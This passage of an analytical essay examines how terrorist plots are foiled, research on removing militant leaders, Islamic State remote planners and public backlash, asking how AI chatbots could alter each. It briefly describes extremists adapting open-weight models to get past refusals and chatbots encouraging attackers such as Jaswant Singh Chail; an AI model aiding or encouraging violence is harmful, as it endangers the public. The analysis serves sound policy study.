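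Studies that look beyond jihadists find that the public plays a larger part in stopping plots. Irving describes a RAND study of 640 plots in the United States between 1995 and 2020 to attack four or more people in a public place. More than half were stopped before anyone was hurt, two-thirds of those because of a tip from the public. One tip came from a grandmother who had read her grandson's plan to attack on the anniversary of the Columbine school shooting. Police informants seldom look for schoolboys, but relatives and classmates see them every day.

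A third study, reported in The American Prospect, covered 86 terrorist plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009. Police officers or the public supplied the first clue in more than 80 per cent of the plots that failed, and intelligence reporting did so in 19 per cent. Its categories differ from START's, so the percentages are hard to compare, but in all three studies the authorities depended heavily on somebody near the plotter noticing something. An extremist outside the networks that police already watch probably has more in common with the grandson than with most of START's jihadists.

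More recent American figures suggest that the authorities can still find people with few contacts. According to WFMD (2026), the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment counted at least three Islamist attacks in the country in 2025 and at least 15 Islamist plotters whom police stopped. Roughly half of the plotters had been in online contact with Islamist terrorists, and the assessment reported no such contact for the rest. It is not clear how many used AI, and nobody can count the plotters who gave up unnoticed.

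### Would a chatbot replace a confidant?

People leak for different reasons, and a chatbot could meet some of their needs better than others. In Rose and Morrison's sample, plotters mostly told the public that they supported Islamic State. They tended to save their intentions and plans for supposed sympathisers, usually sharing them in speech rather than in writing. Rose and Morrison suggest that plotters might leak publicly because they want infamy or want to frighten people, and might talk to sympathisers because they are anxious about the plan or need help with it.

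An extremist can discuss a plan with a chatbot at any hour or have it calm his nerves, as Jaswant Singh Chail did before he went to Windsor Castle. He still needs other people to hear of him if he wants to become famous or frighten his enemies. If chatbots replace human confidants, the police may therefore keep hearing boasts but lose the details of plans, which are much more useful to them.

*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, a study of American mass shooters, suggests that some of them leak their plans as a cry for help. Shooters who had previously been to counselling had about seven times the odds of leaking, although the estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of two to 25. Those who had been suicidal were also more likely to leak. A person in that state might now turn to a chatbot first. It might urge him to speak to a doctor or a relative,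 or it might comfort him just enough that he tells nobody else.

Nobody seems to have measured which of these happens more often. That would require comparing what plotters told chatbots with what similar plotters told people, and there are still too few known cases. The boy in Pirkkala told only a chatbot until just before he attacked, but Bowers kept his plans to himself without a chatbot.

Chatbots may also change what relatives can find. A grandmother who might come across a notebook is much less likely to see a conversation on a locked phone. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to read the conversation and alert the police. If it doesn't, relatives would have to rely on other signs, such as a purchase, a change of mood or a remark over dinner.

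### Undercover stings

A plotter who gets information and encouragement from a chatbot may still want a weapon or a partner, and an undercover officer can pose as a supplier or an accomplice. Of the 61 plots that START says the authorities discovered at the first stage, 14 continued until the plotter had laid out a plan, probably so that investigators could collect enough evidence to prosecute. Another 12 continued until the plotter tried to carry out the plan. In most of those 12, undercover officers supplied a fake bomb or guns that didn't work, and waited for the plotter to try to detonate the bomb or collect the guns.

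Critics call some of these operations entrapment. They argue that a lonely or disturbed man might never have done more than talk if an agent had not offered him a plan, a weapon and encouragement, so the state is punishing a crime it helped to create. Under American federal law, the entrapment defence fails if prosecutors can prove that the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime, even if the government induced him to act.

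Supporters of stings reply that the police cannot safely wait to see which of the men who ask for a bomb will find someone to sell them a real one. The man in a sting also believes the weapon will work, and he still chooses to use it. This answer is strong when he proposed the attack and asked for the weapon himself, but weaker when the agent spent months bringing him to that point, because his choice is then little evidence of what he would have done if left alone.

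Two of Rose and Morrison's cases show how hard it can be to tell whether a suspect would have gone as far without the informant. One man sent an FBI informant propaganda and later told him that he wanted to shoot up a Hindu temple. The informant asked when he was thinking of doing it. The target was the man's own idea, but a critic could say that the question pushed him towards a date. Another man had declared his support for Islamic State on Facebook before he met an informant, and then asked the informant to buy him a pistol. The informant is harder to blame for that request, though no one can know whether the man would have found another seller.

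AI could strengthen both sides of this argument. If a free chatbot would have helped a defendant plan an attack, his lawyer will find it harder to claim that he could never have planned it without the undercover agent. But a detailed plan used to take time and thought. If AI can produce one in a few minutes, the plan becomes weaker evidence that the defendant meant to carry it out.

Stings can also inflate the share of plots counted as foiled, because the count includes plots that an agent led a harmless talker into. START's percentages imply that about 27 plots failed mainly because of informants. Even if all 27 involved harmless people, removing them would lower the share foiled only from 82 to about 77 per cent. The effect could be larger, because some of the plots foiled by surveillance may raise the same doubt.

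A greater harm may be the loss of tips. Irving notes that people worried about a potential shooter are much more likely to talk to him themselves, or do nothing, than to report him. A mother who expects the police to send an informant to befriend her son, and then seek a long sentence, has even more reason to keep quiet. Since so many foiled plots begin with a tip, police who rely on aggressive stings could find fewer of the people they most want to find.

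An attacker who plans to use a kitchen knife or his own car also needs little that an undercover officer could supply. START found that bombings were more common among the foiled plots and armed assaults more common among the successful ones, perhaps because a bomber has more to acquire and more chances to meet someone who would expose the plot. The complicated attacks that AI could help with most usually require materials from people who might report the attacker.

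## Would removing leaders still work?

An informer can often lead the police to a group's leader, but researchers disagree about how much losing him weakens the group. The Shining Path declined after Peru captured Abimael Guzmán in 1992, as did the Kurdish PKK after Turkey captured Abdullah Öcalan in 1999, but al-Qaeda and Hamas have lost many leaders and kept going. Jones and Libicki's totals don't isolate the effect of losing a leader, because they coded it as policing or military force. Bryan Price, Patrick Johnston and Jenna Jordan, who did the main work on the question, reached different answers partly because they studied different groups.

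### Price's survival model

Price argues in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) that militant groups depend on their leaders more than most organisations do. Members who face danger together tend to follow a charismatic person rather than a set of rules. Secrecy discourages a leader from writing down how the group works, and fear of a coup discourages him from training a deputy. Guzmán, the leader of Shining Path, prepared nobody to take over. A group held together by belief also needs someone who can explain what it is fighting for. Drug cartels are just as violent and secretive, but the profits attract new bosses, so the cocaine trade survived the killing of Pablo Escobar.

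To test this, Price followed 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008. States had killed or captured a top leader in 131 of them. He used survival analysis to compare the hazard rates of groups that had lost a leader with those of groups that had not. The hazard ratio is the first rate divided by the second, so a ratio of 2 means that losing a leader doubled a group's chance of ending in the next short period.

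Price's ratios ranged from 3.6 to 6.7, depending on whether he assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or the rest of the group's life. If 5 per cent of groups with their leaders still in place end each year, a ratio of 3.6 would raise that to about 18 per cent. That is a large increase, but most groups would still be active a year later. In fact, only 40 of the 131 groups ended within two years of losing a leader.

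The effect was strongest in young groups. Price estimated the ratio as *e* to the power of (2.17 − 0.073*t*), where *t* is time in years. This gives a ratio of nearly 9 at the start, about 4 after ten years and about 2 after twenty. Price concludes that the effect may disappear at around twenty years, presumably meaning that the estimate has become too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. He describes *t* both as the group's age and as the years since it lost its leader. In his conclusion, he adopts the usual reading, that governments should remove leaders early in a group's life.

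Price also gives the raw counts behind his model. They look especially encouraging for anyone dealing with small groups.

| Members at peak | Ended, of groups that lost a leader to the state | Ended, of groups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 36 of 37 (97%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 100–999 | 39 of 63 (62%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 1,000–10,000 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| More than 10,000 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

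These counts are misleading because they ignore time. A small group that lost its leader in 1975 and faded away in 1990 counts among the 36, even if the two events were unrelated. The comparison in the first row also depends on only 11 groups that kept their leaders, and two more endings among them would have raised their share from 73 to 91 per cent. (The counts also add up to 137 ended groups, while Price's text gives 131.) When police break up a small group, they tend to catch the leader with everyone else, so his capture is part of the ending rather than a separate cause. Once Price took timing into account, small groups ended no sooner than large ones and reacted no differently to losing a leader.

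The small groups in Price's data were also unusually tough, because a group normally had to have carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal, to be included. This rule removes pranksters, such as a German group whose only recorded attack was to throw bags of paint at a ministry, but it also removes groups that broke up after one or two serious attacks, or that police caught before their first. Groups with fewer than 100 members make up nearly two-thirds of the RAND list but only 23 per cent of Price's, and he left out lone actors.

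One objection is that badly run groups tend both to lose their leaders and to collapse, so the loss doesn't cause the collapse. To test this, Price looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, which can happen in any group. Groups that lost leaders this way were about 2.5 times as likely to end as others. This supports his case, but there were few such deaths, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

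He also found that groups were more likely to end after any change of leader, including a resignation or an internal coup, and suggested that states could exploit quarrels instead of killing anyone. This finding is less convincing because his list of leadership changes includes leaders who accepted a ceasefire and entered politics, which is close to an ending in itself.

### Johnston's failed attempts

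Governments choose when to target leaders, and they may do so when they are already winning or when they are desperate. Either habit would distort a comparison between groups that lost a leader and groups that did not. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), tried to avoid this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. In 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, he found 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders, of which 46 succeeded and 72 failed.

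Failed attempts are a useful control because whether an attempt succeeds often depends on luck. In 1916, agents working for the United States poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. Russian agents hid explosives in a car due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his plans changed and he travelled with another driver. If chance separates the successes from the failures, the two sets of campaigns should otherwise be alike, like the two arms of a medical trial. Johnston found that they were similar in democracy, wealth, military strength and terrain, and differed noticeably only in population.

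Campaigns were 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt to remove a leader than in the year of a failed one, and governments were 32 points more likely to win. These differences are large, since about 9 per cent of campaigns ended in an average year and governments won about 5 per cent. Successful attempts were also associated with fewer deaths and attacks, but only after Johnston adjusted for the region and the type of attempt. Failed attempts seemed to do little harm. Johnston still says that removing leaders is no "silver bullet", because most campaigns continued even when an attempt succeeded.

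However, the success of an attempt to remove a leader may depend on more than luck. Johnston points out that a leader's followers sometimes supply the information governments use to find him. Attempts may therefore succeed more often against groups that informers have already penetrated, and those groups would be more likely to lose anyway. Some of the effect Johnston attributes to removing leaders might then be due to infiltration.

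His results also conflict with Price's. He found a larger effect in campaigns that had lasted more than ten years than in shorter ones, though he had only 27 observations of long campaigns. He also found a clear benefit from killing leaders but no significant benefit from capturing them, whereas Price found no difference between the two. Johnston's finding about capture probably doesn't apply to a small cell, which matters because police in Europe and North America normally make arrests. An insurgent army may fight on to get its captured leader released, which three accomplices in a flat can't do.

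### Jordan's case against decapitation

Jordan's first large study covered 298 leader removals from 1945 to 2004. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, a removal counted as a success if the group was inactive for two years afterwards, and only 17 per cent qualified. Groups that had kept their leaders were more likely to collapse than groups that had lost them. The difference was greatest for large, old and religious groups.

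In *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), Jordan extended the data to 1,276 cases between 1970 and 2016 and again found no significant effect on a group's survival. She attributes this resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. A group with a bureaucracy has deputies, written procedures and people who know their jobs, so it can replace a leader quickly. Popular support gives it money and recruits while it recovers. A religious or separatist cause usually exists in the community already and does not depend on one person to explain it. Smaller and younger groups are less likely to have a bureaucracy, so they are more likely to fall apart after losing a leader.

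Price objected that Jordan's original two-year test was too strict. He compared it to abandoning chemotherapy because of how patients feel in the first weeks. Jordan (2012) replied in *Article Review 15*, a review of Price's and Johnston's studies, that if a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may be the cause. Both points are reasonable. A survival model compares groups year by year, so it doesn't need a fixed deadline, but it can't show that an arrest in the first year contributed to a group's ending in the ninth.

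Jordan also criticized Price for never defining charisma and for treating all militant groups as if they depended on it, although some have developed routines that outlast any leader. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, for example, kept bureaucratic records despite the risk to its security. Jordan argued that because Price's theory ignores this difference between groups, it predicts that removing leaders will work nearly everywhere and can't explain why Hamas survived when other groups did not.

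Jordan's main criticisms of Johnston were that he studied insurgencies, looked only at top leaders and did not compare his cases with groups whose leaders nobody had attacked. His article had partly answered the last criticism with a second analysis, which compared similar years with and without attempts. It found that a successful attempt raised the chance of a government victory by about 29 percentage points, while a failed one made almost no difference. But Jordan is right that a failed strike can do damage that his outcome measures would miss, such as killing bystanders and giving their relatives a motive for revenge.

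Counting removals instead of groups also gives too much weight to groups that survive. A group that collapses after one arrest adds one case, whereas a group that survives can lose leader after leader and add dozens. *Killing Terrorist Leaders Is No Silver Bullet* (Clarke, 2021) cites Jordan's figure of 288 operations against al-Qaeda and its affiliates, more than a fifth of her 1,276 cases. The 17 per cent success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a small group survives its first loss. Jordan's comparison between groups that did and did not lose leaders is better evidence, although states probably pursue the most durable groups hardest.

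Her data on attacks have weaknesses too. Craig Whiteside of the US Naval War College notes, in a roundtable on her book that Tankel introduces in *No Silver Bullets*, that she credits al-Qaeda in Iraq with five attacks in 2006. He had collected 1,104 media statements that the group and its successor issued that year, over 90 per cent of which claimed at least one attack. Whiteside still agrees with her overall conclusion. In his account, the death of the group's founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006 rid it of a controversial foreigner and led it to create a standard procedure for choosing leaders. Later leaders were little-known men whose authority came from the position they held.

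Another contributor to the roundtable, Megan Stewart, suggests that Jordan has really shown that insurgent movements are more resilient than terrorist groups. The features that protect a group, such as a bureaucracy and popular support, are largely what make it an insurgency. This removes much of the disagreement about small groups, since Jordan expects them to be vulnerable and Price found that removing leaders had large effects on young groups. Neither had data that separated groups of five from groups of ninety, but nothing in Jordan's theory suggests that five people with no deputies or supporters would cope well with losing their leader.

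### What leaders hold back

A leader may also restrain his followers by forbidding an attack that would embarrass the cause or insisting on a military target. Good Authority, a political science blog, reviewed the conflicting research in 2015 and warned that killing leaders might loosen command and control and encourage more radical people to take over. Jordan notes that some studies found that attacks on civilians increased after groups lost leaders. Clarke adds that splinter groups more violent than the original may form.

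The evidence is mixed. Good Authority also reports Daniel Byman's argument that Hamas's attacks on Israelis became less lethal after successful strikes on its leaders. Brian Phillips found that violence by Mexican drug cartels fell in the short term after they lost leaders but rose in the long term. The reductions came only when the authorities arrested middle managers rather than killing them. Cartels fight over territory and profits, so these findings may not apply well to militants.

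Losing a leader who restrains the others could matter even in a very small group. Suppose a cautious man has persuaded two angrier friends to keep preparing and not to attack yet. If the police arrest only him, the other two may attack at once because they expect to be arrested next. After Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb-maker, was assassinated, Hamas retaliated with four bus bombings that killed more than fifty people. Jordan cites the case to illustrate her observation that the leaders whose deaths provoke revenge tend to be the more popular ones. She also notes that a revenge attack takes only a few people.

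This is a reason to arrest everyone at the same time, but only a weak reason to leave the leader free, since he may just be delaying the attack until he can kill more people.

### Removing the leader of a tiny group

Arresting the leader of a group of four removes a quarter of its members, and he may also be the one with the money, the contacts or the flat. The evidence that leads police to him will often lead them to the others. They may therefore end up arresting the whole group, in which case it makes little difference whether AI could have replaced him.

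AI matters more when some members stay free, perhaps because the police did not know about them or could not prove they had broken the law. In the past, the remaining members might have had no idea how to continue. Price argues that secretive groups struggle to replace a leader partly because they write little down, and AI could reduce that weakness. If the group had planned with a chatbot, the remaining members might find the plan in a shared account. If they didn't, they could ask a chatbot for a new one. A group a few months old would then recover in a way that used to require years of building routines and training deputies.

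That recovery would be incomplete, because a plan does not replace the missing person's labour. A group of four that loses one member loses a quarter of its capacity to act. The records that help a successor also help the police, which is why the leaders Price describes avoided keeping them. A seized phone with months of planning on it could provide the evidence to convict people whom nobody had suspected.

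A chatbot also lacks authority. When two members disagree about whether to go on, each can ask it for advice, but neither has to accept the answer. A human leader can shame a member who wants to leave or remind him of a promise. Members might agree to treat a chatbot's advice as binding, but it is hard to see why they would when their freedom was at stake. AI therefore seems better able to replace a leader's planning than the members' sense of obligation to him.

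The case is different if the leader was the only one who needed the others. A man who would once have recruited three friends because he could not do the research alone might now use AI instead. Police would then have to find a lone actor rather than remove a group's leader.

### The Islamic State's remote planners

Clarke writes that decapitation "is not a viable tactic" against movements that have adopted leaderless resistance. That is true of the movement as a whole, but such movements can still have influential promoters, like the two people American prosecutors charged with leading Terrorgram. The Islamic State went further and guided isolated sympathisers personally. Its remote planners, working mostly from Syria and Iraq, found supporters on social media, moved the conversation to encrypted apps, advised them on targets and methods, and encouraged those who were losing their nerve.

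One of the best known was Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had moved to Syria. He was in contact with one of the two gunmen who attacked an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas, in May 2015. An American drone strike killed Hussain that August. In 2016 Rachid Kassim, a Frenchman with the Islamic State, urged followers on the messaging service Telegram to attack in France. He was presumed dead after an American strike near Mosul in February 2017. A French court later convicted him in his absence of complicity in the murder of a priest in Normandy in July 2016.

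Remote planning continued after Hussain was killed, and after an air strike in August 2016 killed Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, who ran the Islamic State's operations outside Syria and Iraq. Jordan writes that the group kept gaining recruits and carrying out attacks in the following months. Remote planners were fairly easy to replace because the work took a phone, a language and some standing among supporters, and they did not have to hold an organisation together as Guzmán had.

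Attacks in the West linked to the Islamic State became rarer after 2017. That year the group lost Mosul and Raqqa, where its planners had worked in relative safety. Nobody can tell how much of the decline came from killing planners and how much from the loss of territory. Clarke thinks targeted killing worked best against al-Qaeda where the United States removed people planning attacks abroad, or large parts of a network at once. The same may have been true of the Islamic State, since steady losses among planners would at least have cut short some of their conversations with attackers.

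The practice may not have disappeared entirely. About half of the Islamist plotters whom American police stopped in 2025 had been in online contact with terrorists, though it is unclear how many received detailed guidance.

### Could a chatbot take a planner's place?

A chatbot could do some of a remote planner's work. Unlike a human planner, it can talk to thousands of people at once, in any language and at any hour, and it can't be eliminated by an air strike. Chatbots encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail and helped the boy in Pirkkala plan his attack, but neither case shows that a human planner would have been less effective or that the attacker would otherwise have looked for one.

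Ordinary commercial chatbots are an unreliable source of help for attackers because their makers train them to refuse such requests, and their replies may discourage violence. An extremist could get around this by adapting an open-weight model to agree with him, but that would not fully replace a human planner. Hussain and Kassim had their own aims. They approached people who had not yet decided to attack, pressed those who hesitated and steered them towards targets that suited the Islamic State. A chatbot normally responds only after the user starts a conversation, and the user can close it when he has doubts.

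Extremists could build a chatbot that started conversations and kept returning to them. It would be more like a human recruiter, but someone would have to set it up, decide whom it contacted and keep it running on platforms that were trying to remove it. That person would be a leader of sorts, and police could arrest him. Unlike a human planner's conversations, the chatbot's might continue after the arrest, either because investigators had not found its server or because other people had copied the model.

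Planners also introduced followers to one another and connected them to the organisation. A sympathiser who spoke to Kassim could believe that the Islamic State knew his name and would honour him afterwards. A chatbot can call a user a soldier of the cause, but he may well doubt that it represents any organisation. It is probably a poor substitute for someone who wants to belong to a real army, at least while that army's members still answer messages, though the difference might not matter to a nihilist who wants no organisation's approval.

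Boko Haram offers some support for this, since its factions had chatbots but still relied on Islamic State operatives, even to learn how to use the chatbots.

### A dead leader's influence

Leaders could influence people after their deaths long before AI. In September 2011 an American drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric in Yemen whom officials had linked to several plots in the West. His lectures stayed online for years, and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, had them in his files. After the strike al-Awlaki could no longer advise attackers or choose targets, but his lectures could still persuade people who had never met him.

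AI could restore part of what the strike removed. Unlike a recorded lecture, a chatbot built from a dead man's recordings could imitate his voice, comment on events after his death and answer a listener's own doubts. This might strongly affect an isolated person who already admired the speaker, even if he knew the voice was artificial.

It is less certain how far others would accept an imitation of a dead leader as a guide. Anyone can make one, so two factions could produce versions that gave opposite instructions, and an intelligence service could add a third. Followers would need somebody they trusted to tell them which was genuine. After Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died in 2019, the Islamic State announced a successor without revealing his identity, and Whiteside, in Tankel's roundtable, observes that none of the group's provinces abroad renounced their allegiance. This suggests that followers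 can accept a leader they cannot identify if an organisation they trust vouches for him. An imitation would need a similar endorsement, and a scattered movement has no organisation to give one.

### Remove him or watch him?

A living planner is also a source of information. Clarke describes the choice between removing a leader and continuing to monitor him, since his contacts can reveal how a group works and what it intends. This choice mattered especially with the Islamic State's planners, because each was in touch with would-be attackers whom the police might not otherwise have found. Undercover officers could also pose as sympathisers and wait for a planner to approach them.

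If chatbots took over much of this work, the authorities would lose those openings. An attacker who got all his advice from a model on his own computer would have no contact abroad whose messages an intelligence service could intercept. Governments have had to weigh the harm a planner might do against the people he might lead them to. If a private chatbot replaced him, they would still face the harm but would have no planner to remove or to lead them to others.

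## Would loss of popular support still work?

Some of the groups in Jordan's data survived the loss of their leaders because sympathisers kept giving them money and recruits. A group can lose those sympathisers by killing people they did not want harmed, which makes the police's job much easier. This has happened to organisations with a hundred or more members, but whether it could happen to three people using AI depends on what they still need from others.

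### What supporters provide

A constituency's silence probably matters more to a militant group than its money, shelter or recruits. Dozens of neighbours may notice strangers entering and leaving a house, and the group is safe only while none of those neighbours calls the police. Some keep quiet because they support the cause, others because they distrust the police or fear the group.

Groups also avoid some targets because they want to keep this support. In its handbook, the Provisional IRA accused the SDLP, a rival nationalist party, of collaborating with the enemy. It still ruled out attacks on the party's politicians because they represented the community the IRA claimed to fight for.

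Backlash begins when a group kills people its supporters consider innocent or their own. Donors stop giving, recruits stay away, witnesses start talking, and politicians find it easier to pass harsh laws. Cronin, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, calls a group's own targeting errors one of the classic reasons for losing popular support. Her example is Egyptian Islamic Jihad, which caused widespread revulsion in 1993 and was then largely destroyed by the Egyptian government. Its leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later joined al-Qaeda, and Cronin thinks a letter he sent to al-Qaeda's commander in Iraq in 2005 reflects that experience. The Egyptian case shows why the effect of backlash is hard to measure, since the state was attacking the group at the same time.

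### The Real IRA after Omagh

Members of the Provisional IRA who rejected its ceasefire formed the Real IRA in November 1997. On the afternoon of Saturday 15 August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement, the group left a 500-pound car bomb in the mainly Catholic town of Omagh. Its telephone warnings gave the wrong location, so the police moved shoppers towards the bomb. The explosion killed 29 people, one of them pregnant with twins.

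The Real IRA suspended its operations three days later and declared a full ceasefire on 8 September. A former member said that the bombing had stopped the flow of recruits. According to Mapping Militants, a research project that profiles armed groups, public anger forced the group's leader, Michael McKevitt, and his wife to leave their home in Dundalk.

Soon after the bombing, a Provisional IRA member told the Irish magazine Magill that the Real IRA had "destroyed themselves". In the same article, *Inside The Real IRA*, one of the Real IRA's leaders predicted that the group would suffer a severe setback but could recover. He was nearly right. The Irish Times reported that the dissidents' leaders had no intention of retiring, although many observers thought the group was finished. The leaders used the ceasefire to regroup and buy weapons from the Balkans. In September 2000 the group fired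 a missile at the London headquarters of the intelligence service MI6, and in March 2001 it bombed the BBC.

Omagh changed the group's choice of targets more than its willingness to fight. Its leaders believed a second Omagh would destroy them, so they turned to symbolic targets in England and avoided large bombs in Northern Irish towns. The group killed no one else until August 2002, when a bomb at a British army base in Derry killed a civilian worker.

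The group also faced other pressures. Provisional IRA men visited about 60 of its members and associates at home and threatened them. The British and Irish governments rushed through new laws, one of which let Irish courts treat a suspect's refusal to answer questions as evidence against him. Public outrage made those laws possible, so they were partly a result of the backlash.

David Rupert, the Real IRA's most damaging informer, was an American businessman working for MI5 and the FBI. He had infiltrated the group at a high level by April 1998, according to Rights and Security International's *A Report into the Omagh Bombing, 15 August 1998*, and that month he named Omagh as a possible target. His informing began before the bombing, so it did not depend on the backlash. He later became the main witness against McKevitt, who received a 20-year sentence in 2003 for directing terrorism. The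 backlash and the Provisionals' threats probably explain the 1998 ceasefire, which came within weeks of the bombing. Arrests and informers better explain the group's weakness after 2001.

Even then the group did not disappear. Its estimated membership fell only from 100–200 in 1998 to 80–100 in 2008, and its gunmen killed two soldiers in 2009. In 2012 it merged with other dissidents to form the New IRA, so by Jones and Libicki's stricter definition it had not ended. It did not lack money either. The Irish police estimated that it raised £40 million in its first five years, partly from donors but also from smuggling, which does not require public approval.

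### American militias after Oklahoma City

On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. They shared the ideology of the militias, paramilitary groups that believed the US government was part of a conspiracy to impose a world dictatorship. But according to the ADL, neither man had joined one.

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) counted the militias each year as part of a wider anti-government "Patriot" movement. CBS News published its totals.

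| Year | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot groups | 224 | 858 | 523 | 435 | 217 | 194 |

The Christian Science Monitor's *A McVeigh legacy* reports a backlash within the militias after the Oklahoma City bombing. Following an early spike in interest, many law-abiding members found the bombing so repulsive that they left, and some militias expelled their most radical members. SPLC's *Red Hot Patriot Movement Cools Down* argues instead that the bombing did not even slow the movement's growth. Within weeks, Patriots were claiming that the government had carried out the attack itself to justify harsh new laws. According to the ADL, the publicity drove some members out but also introduced the movement to people who had never heard of it.

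The totals fit the SPLC's view better, since the number of groups almost quadrupled in the year after the bombing. But they count groups rather than people, so a militia that lost half its members still counted as one, and one that split over the bombing counted as two. Early revulsion could therefore have been stronger than it appears from the totals.

Some events that are popularly used to explain the later fall came too late to explain most of it. Many Patriots had stockpiled supplies because they expected computers to fail at the start of 2000, and they felt foolish when nothing happened, but the number of groups had already dropped by three-quarters by then. Time's *Tired Of Training For The Apocalypse* argues that the presidential election later that year robbed the movement of its favourite villains. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), many observers blamed the attacks of 11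 September 2001 for the decline of violent extremist groups.

Law enforcement fits the dates better. The FBI added close to 500 counter-terrorism agents after Oklahoma City, and in 1996 alone authorities made major arrests of militia members in four states. The SPLC also thinks many people got bored or tired. Others moved to openly racist groups, which is closer to splintering than to an ending. Revulsion at the bombing may have contributed slowly, by making membership embarrassing to explain to an employer or a wife, but the totals don't isolate its effect.

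The movement later recovered. The ADL counted about 30 militia groups in 2003 and more than 200 by late 2009, after social media had made recruitment easier and Barack Obama's election had given members a new enemy.

Backlash is much less effective against lone actors than against organisations. Supporters knew that the Real IRA had bombed Omagh, so they could punish it by leaving. A man who attacks by himself may disgust everyone who shares his beliefs, but they have no organisation to leave, and the movement that influenced him can deny any connection. The militias could disown McVeigh, for example, because he had never been a member.

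### When the state drives supporters back

Governments can also waste a public backlash against militants through repression. Cronin cites Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot civil rights marchers in Northern Ireland in 1972, as repression that drew sympathy to the militants' cause. In *Repression Hurts*, Daxecker and Hess (2012) tested how often this happens. They applied survival analysis to 539 groups from Jones and Libicki's list that were active between 1976 and 2006, and compared countries using a five-point scale of state violence. The lowest score means that torture is rare and the police don't imprison people for their views, while a four means that murder, disappearances and torture are common.

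In democracies, moving from 1.5 to 4.5 on this scale raised a group's expected lifespan from about 13 years to 21. In non-democracies, it cut the expected lifespan from about 25 years to 13. Daxecker and Hess argue that a democracy depends on the public's belief that it is acting fairly. When people lose that belief, locals stop helping the police, more of them join the militants, and voters may remove the leaders responsible. An authoritarian government has less public trust to lose. In democracies, repression also made negotiated settlements less likely.

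Some of this association may exist because a long and bloody campaign can push a democracy into harsher measures. The scale also measures how a state treats its whole population, not a particular group. Daxecker and Hess expected only indiscriminate repression to backfire, so their results don't count against arresting five suspects on good evidence.

Based on a meta-analysis, Zhukov (2023) argues instead that the effect of repression depends on whether it passes a threshold. Moderate violence inflames opposition, and only extreme violence suppresses it. He stresses that going that far conflicts with preserving civil liberties. A democracy could not use violence on that scale and remain a democracy, so for one facing a handful of extremists, the two studies have much the same practical implication.

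A government's mistakes can help a very small group even if they bring in few recruits. One angry man was enough to avenge the prisoners whom Spain tortured at Montjuich. Losing tips from the public would probably do more harm than provoking new recruits. Daxecker and Hess cite surveys in which Muslims in the United States and Britain were less willing to alert the police to threats if they believed that Muslims faced discrimination. A lone plotter's relatives and friends may be the only people who could warn anyone, so a government that frightens them into silence gives him some of the protection that the IRA got from its supporters.

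### People with no supporters to lose

Many nihilistic violent extremists have no constituency that could turn against them. They want society to collapse, so public horror at an attack does not undermine their plan and may be what they hoped for.

The question matters most for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. CSIS argues that even the Islamic State has constituents and would not want a weapon to harm large numbers of them. A contagious disease could easily do that. CSIS therefore sees a greater danger in nihilists, cults and others who want mass death for its own sake. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but having a constituency is only a weak safeguard. The Real IRA had one when it left its bomb in a Catholic town, and it learned what its supporters would not accept only after the bomb had killed 29 people.

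An attacker without a constituency can still have an audience. One inspired by Terrorgram, for example, could expect admiration from people who would never shelter or fund him. Such an audience rewards attacks that would drive away an ordinary militant group's supporters. Other lone attackers want a wider public to take their side. A man who believes he is fighting for the unemployed or a persecuted minority has a reason to avoid killing people whom that group would mourn, even if no one in it has heard of him.

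Lone plotters also depend on people who don't share their cause. If a teenager lives with his parents, they provide his room, his meals and probably his internet connection. He can quickly lose all of these if they discover what he is planning, and the studies of foiled plots show that families and acquaintances do report people. This is the nearest equivalent to backlash for someone who acts alone, with the advantage that it can happen before he has hurt anyone.

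### What AI could replace

AI could supply some of what supporters used to provide, such as money, through fraud. Militants could already replace donations with crime, as the Real IRA's smuggling shows, but AI might extend that option to people with no criminal contacts. CSIS cautions that militants are generally worse at crime than professional criminals and that financial surveillance keeps improving. However, a very small group needs little money.

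AI can also reduce the need for recruits, but it can't hide a wanted man or stop his neighbours from reporting him. A lone actor with his own flat doesn't need a safe house before his first attack, but he will need one afterwards if he hopes to attack again.

However, a chatbot could weaken the effect of rejection. After Omagh, members of the Real IRA had to face neighbours who despised them, and many left. Someone who spends his evenings with a chatbot that gives him approval may care less what his neighbours think. Jaswant Singh Chail got such reassurance before he went to Windsor Castle. But nobody has shown that this kind of relationship can continue despite the disgust of an attacker's own family.

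AI could also help militants avoid blame for an attack. Supporters can only turn against a group for an attack if they know it was responsible. The Patriots blamed the government for Oklahoma City without any fabricated evidence, and some sympathisers of the Real IRA hinted that someone in the security forces had secretly allowed the Omagh bombing. CSIS warns that extremists could now fabricate images, audio and video in the confused hours after an attack, and that false material can serve their purpose without fully convincing anyone. A supporter looking for a reason to stay loyal may need only a little doubt. Forged evidence of a police atrocity could also provoke riots, and a heavy-handed response would create real grievances.

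### Could AI manufacture support?

Militants who lack a base of support might try to use AI to build one. Two large experiments in 2026 measured how well AI persuades people, and their results seem at first to conflict.

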